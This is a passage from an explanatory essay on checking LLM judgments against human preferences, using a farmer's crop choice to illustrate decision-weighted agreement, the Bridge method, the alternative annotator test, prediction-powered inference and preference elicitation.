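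Two rankers each make one mistake. Ranker X puts mild-year grapes above drought avocados, and Ranker Y puts mild-year avocados above mild-year grapes. If the program fits Bradley-Terry scores with the penalty used earlier, the four places in each ranking get scores of 2.29, 0.71, −0.71 and −2.29. Weighting these by probability gives:

| | Pairs in agreement with the farmer | Average for avocados | Average for grapes | Advice |
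|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's own ranking | 6 of 6 | 0.04 | −0.04 | Avocados |
| Ranker X | 5 of 6 | −0.36 | 1.15 | Grapes |
| Ranker Y | 5 of 6 | 1.11 | −1.11 | Avocados |

Both rankers have an agreement rate of 83%. Ranker X's mistake lowers the farmer's expected utility by 7.5 points, while Ranker Y's mistake doesn't lower it because it favours the fruit that was already the better choice.

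Decision-weighted agreement takes this into account by weighting each pair in proportion to how much a mistake on it would reduce the right action's lead. The farmer's ranking has three neighbouring pairs. Swapping the top two harvests, or the bottom two, cuts the avocados' lead by about 1.58. Swapping the middle two increases the lead, so that pair gets no weight. On these three pairs, Ranker X's decision-weighted agreement is 50% and Ranker Y's is 100%. The farmer's full ranking isn't available in practice, but a program could calculate approximate weights from the model's ranking.

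Ranker X also shows why the same-state questions should ask how much each difference matters. It picks the right fruit in both states, so asking only which fruit is better wouldn't reveal its mistake. Its scores put avocados ahead by 3 in a drought and grapes ahead by 3 in a mild year, but for the farmer, the difference is six times as large in a drought as in a mild year.

### Modelling the gap with Bridge

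Once we have some human answers, we can look for patterns in the ranker's mistakes. Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical method for this called Bridge. It assumes that people's preference for one item over another has an underlying strength, Zʰ, and that the strength of the model's preference is

Zˡ = β · Zʰ + γ · X

Here X is a feature that may influence the model more or less than it influences people, such as the word "increase" in a harvest's description. The coefficient γ measures that difference, and β adjusts for the model being more or less confident than people.

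For a choice between two harvests, the method works like this:

1. Find the probability p that the model prefers the first harvest, either from the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer or by asking it many times.
2. Convert this probability to log odds, Zˡ = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the human answers from Zˡ and X, which gives β and γ.
4. For new pairs, predict the human preference from (Zˡ − γ · X) / β.

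Suppose the model ranks an avocado harvest above the alternative with a probability of 90%, so Zˡ is 2.2. If β is 2, the corrected strength is 1.1, which gives a 75% chance that a person would agree. If the description also contains the word "increase" and γ is 1, the strength falls to 0.6 and the chance to 65%.

Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six models on 2,780 scored responses and 5,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. They fitted it to 20 to 320 human labels, without using any features. Its predictions matched people's judgements better than the models' raw answers did, and were never worse than those of an ordinary logistic regression on the raw probabilities.

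Polo and colleagues then added features to see where people and models differed. In the chatbot comparisons, people gave more credit than the models did for long and creative answers, while the models gave more credit for bold text. The length result contradicts earlier research suggesting that model judges overrate long answers. They think the results differ because they analysed individual answers, whereas the earlier work compared whole systems. They found no significant gaps on technical questions, but they had fewer of them.

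DeLLMa would need changes to use Bridge, because a single ranking gives an order but no probabilities. The difference between two Bradley-Terry scores is in log odds, so it could replace Zˡ, though its size depends partly on regularisation.

The choice of features matters more. Without features, Bridge can make the ranker less confident or shift all its answers in one direction, but it can't correct a mistake that affects only some harvests. If the ranker is too favourable to crops that need a lot of water, Bridge can correct this only if someone thinks to include water use as a feature. Polo and colleagues also warn that leaving out an important feature can distort the results, and that the coefficients describe associations, not causes.

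### Could the model replace a human judge?

A model can be as useful as another person without agreeing with people perfectly. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether a model is that useful. At least three people and the model judge the same items, usually 50 to 100. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the others' judgments.

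Suppose three growers compare 100 pairs of harvests. On 85 pairs, the model matches the other two growers at least as well as the first grower does. On 88 pairs, the first grower matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both. The model trails by 3 percentage points, but the test allows a shortfall of up to ε because the model is cheaper. If a t-test shows that the shortfall is reliably smaller than ε, the model counts as beating that grower. The analyst repeats this for each grower and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the growers.

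The result depends heavily on the handicap. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In this example, the model would beat the first grower with a handicap of 0.2 but not with 0.1. In their experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the handicap was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. So a pass partly reflects how much accuracy the analyst will give up to save money.

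The test can also give a different result from a simple agreement rate. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority answer only 39% of the time when sorting word associations into 16 types, but it passed because people rarely agreed with each other either. GPT-4o failed on comparing chatbot conversations, although it matched the majority 68% of the time. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

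Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of the test for cases with only one trusted expert, which fits the farmer better. It treats her answers as the standard and compares how well they are predicted by the model and by people who might answer for her, such as a farm adviser. If the adviser does better, the farmer may prefer to pay the adviser.

The original test requires the same people to judge all the items. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human answers for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's. It compares the agreement within the two sets using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With three answers per item, the allowed loss is

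ε = 0.1 · (1 − human agreement)

The model passes if its loss is within this limit in at least about 95% of the samples.

DeLLMa's published averages are enough for a rough calculation. It assumes that both items in a pair were equally likely to win and ignores "uncertain" answers:

| | People only | One person replaced by GPT-4 | Lowest acceptable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
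| ICLR version | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

GPT-4 does not meet the limit with the preprint's figures but does with the ICLR version's, even though it agreed with people slightly less often there. The limit was lower in the ICLR version because the people agreed less with each other. A real test would need the individual answers, since sampling error could still make GPT-4 fail. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1.

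The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One image dataset had known right answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people passed there, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

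A model can pass with all the annotators together and still fail in some demographic groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed overall, but only one passed in each of 13 groups.

A model can also score higher on an agreement test when its answers hide disagreement among people. If 60% of farmers prefer avocados in some state and 40% prefer grapes, a model that always chooses avocados agrees with a random farmer 60% of the time, while a model that reproduces the split agrees only 52% of the time. Omar and colleagues propose a stricter test, which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much. The stricter test is useful for describing what farmers in general want, but a model of a particular farmer's preferences still needs to be tested against her own answers.

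### Correcting many model answers with a few human ones

Human answers can also correct a model's estimate directly. In 2023, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a method for this called prediction-powered inference. It takes the average of many model answers and adds a correction from a random sample that people have judged too:

estimate = (average model answer on all items) + (average of human answer − model answer on the sample)

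Suppose the model ranks avocados as better for the farmer than grapes in 620 of 1,000 states. She then judges a random 50 of the 1,000 states herself. The model ranks avocados higher in 30 of these and she does in 24, so the model overstates their share by 12 percentage points. Subtracting this from the model's 62% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

How much the model's answers help depends on how often they match hers. If the model's answers differ from hers on 10 of the 50 states, the margin of error is about 12.3 points, compared with 13.8 from her answers alone. Without the model, she would have to judge about 63 states to get the same margin.

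At GPT-4's agreement rate of 68.4%, the basic method would probably be worse than ignoring the model, because the correction would be noisier than her answers. Scaling down the model's answers avoids this problem, but the benefit is small. If each fruit is better in about half the states, 100 human answers combined with the scaled-down model answers would be about as informative as 116 human answers alone.

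The same method can correct the average difference in utility between two fruits, which is what the decision depends on. The farmer would have to state her own utility differences on the model's scale, for example in dollars. The correction would remove the model's average bias relative to her answers, which collecting more rankings could not do.

### What the farmer can audit

Liu and colleagues describe DeLLMa as human-auditable, meaning that users can understand its decisions and verify their quality. The farmer can inspect the forecast and the utilities, which can help explain a decision.

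Verifying the decision is harder. With 64 states and seven fruits, there are 448 utilities. If one apple harvest has a utility of 0.75 and another 0.34, a reviewer can only judge whether that gap is right by thinking about the harvests herself. The utilities also depend on settings such as the softmax temperature, whose effects she is unlikely to notice.

To make the audit manageable, a program could sort the states by how much each contributes to the winning fruit's lead. If most of the avocados' lead comes from five drought states, the user can concentrate on those. But the human study of DeLLMa measured how often people and models agreed, and didn't test whether people can find mistakes in its output. Researchers could test this by planting errors, such as treating a price fall as a rise, and counting how many users notice.

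### Leaving the values to the farmer

Alternatively, the farmer could answer the questions about values. The model or an ordinary program would estimate each harvest's income, water use and other measures, and the farmer's answers would determine how much weight each measure gets.

She would need far fewer comparisons if a program chose them well. Suppose income has weight w, saving water has weight 1 − w, and both measures run from 0 to 1. The program first offers her a choice between an extra 0.2 on income and an extra 0.2 on water. If she picks income, w must be above 0.5. It then offers an extra 0.1 on income or 0.3 on water. If she picks income again, w must be above 0.75. Each answer halves the range of possible values for w, so five consistent answers narrow it to about 0.03.

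Zilberstein and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this idea for the six measures in their transplant study. After each answer, their program rules out the weights that conflict with that answer, then chooses a question that divides the remaining weights. In simulations, this method found the weights precisely enough in fewer than about 50 questions, while randomly chosen questions had not done so after 250.

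This efficiency depends on assuming that utility is a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, finding the best outcome for even two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of measures. A weighted sum of income and water also can't express a special fear of bankruptcy. To include that fear, the program would need another measure, such as whether income falls below what the farmer owes.

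A model can also help structure the decision before anyone assigns utilities. *LAMDA* describes a workflow in which a language model turns a written description into an influence diagram, a chart of choices, unknowns, goals and the links between them. The workflow checks the model's output and has the model redo faulty parts. On a new set of typical decision problems, the workflow led to better decisions than language models made alone or with chain-of-thought prompts. The researchers also applied it to disease-control experts' discussions of a hypothetical pandemic, and they expect people to review and refine the diagrams.

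The farmer's diagram could have arrows from drought to yield and from yield to price, links that DeLLMa's forecast leaves out. She could add water use to the goals or point out a missing cost before the model ranks anything. Checking a dozen arrows is also more realistic for her than auditing 448 utilities.
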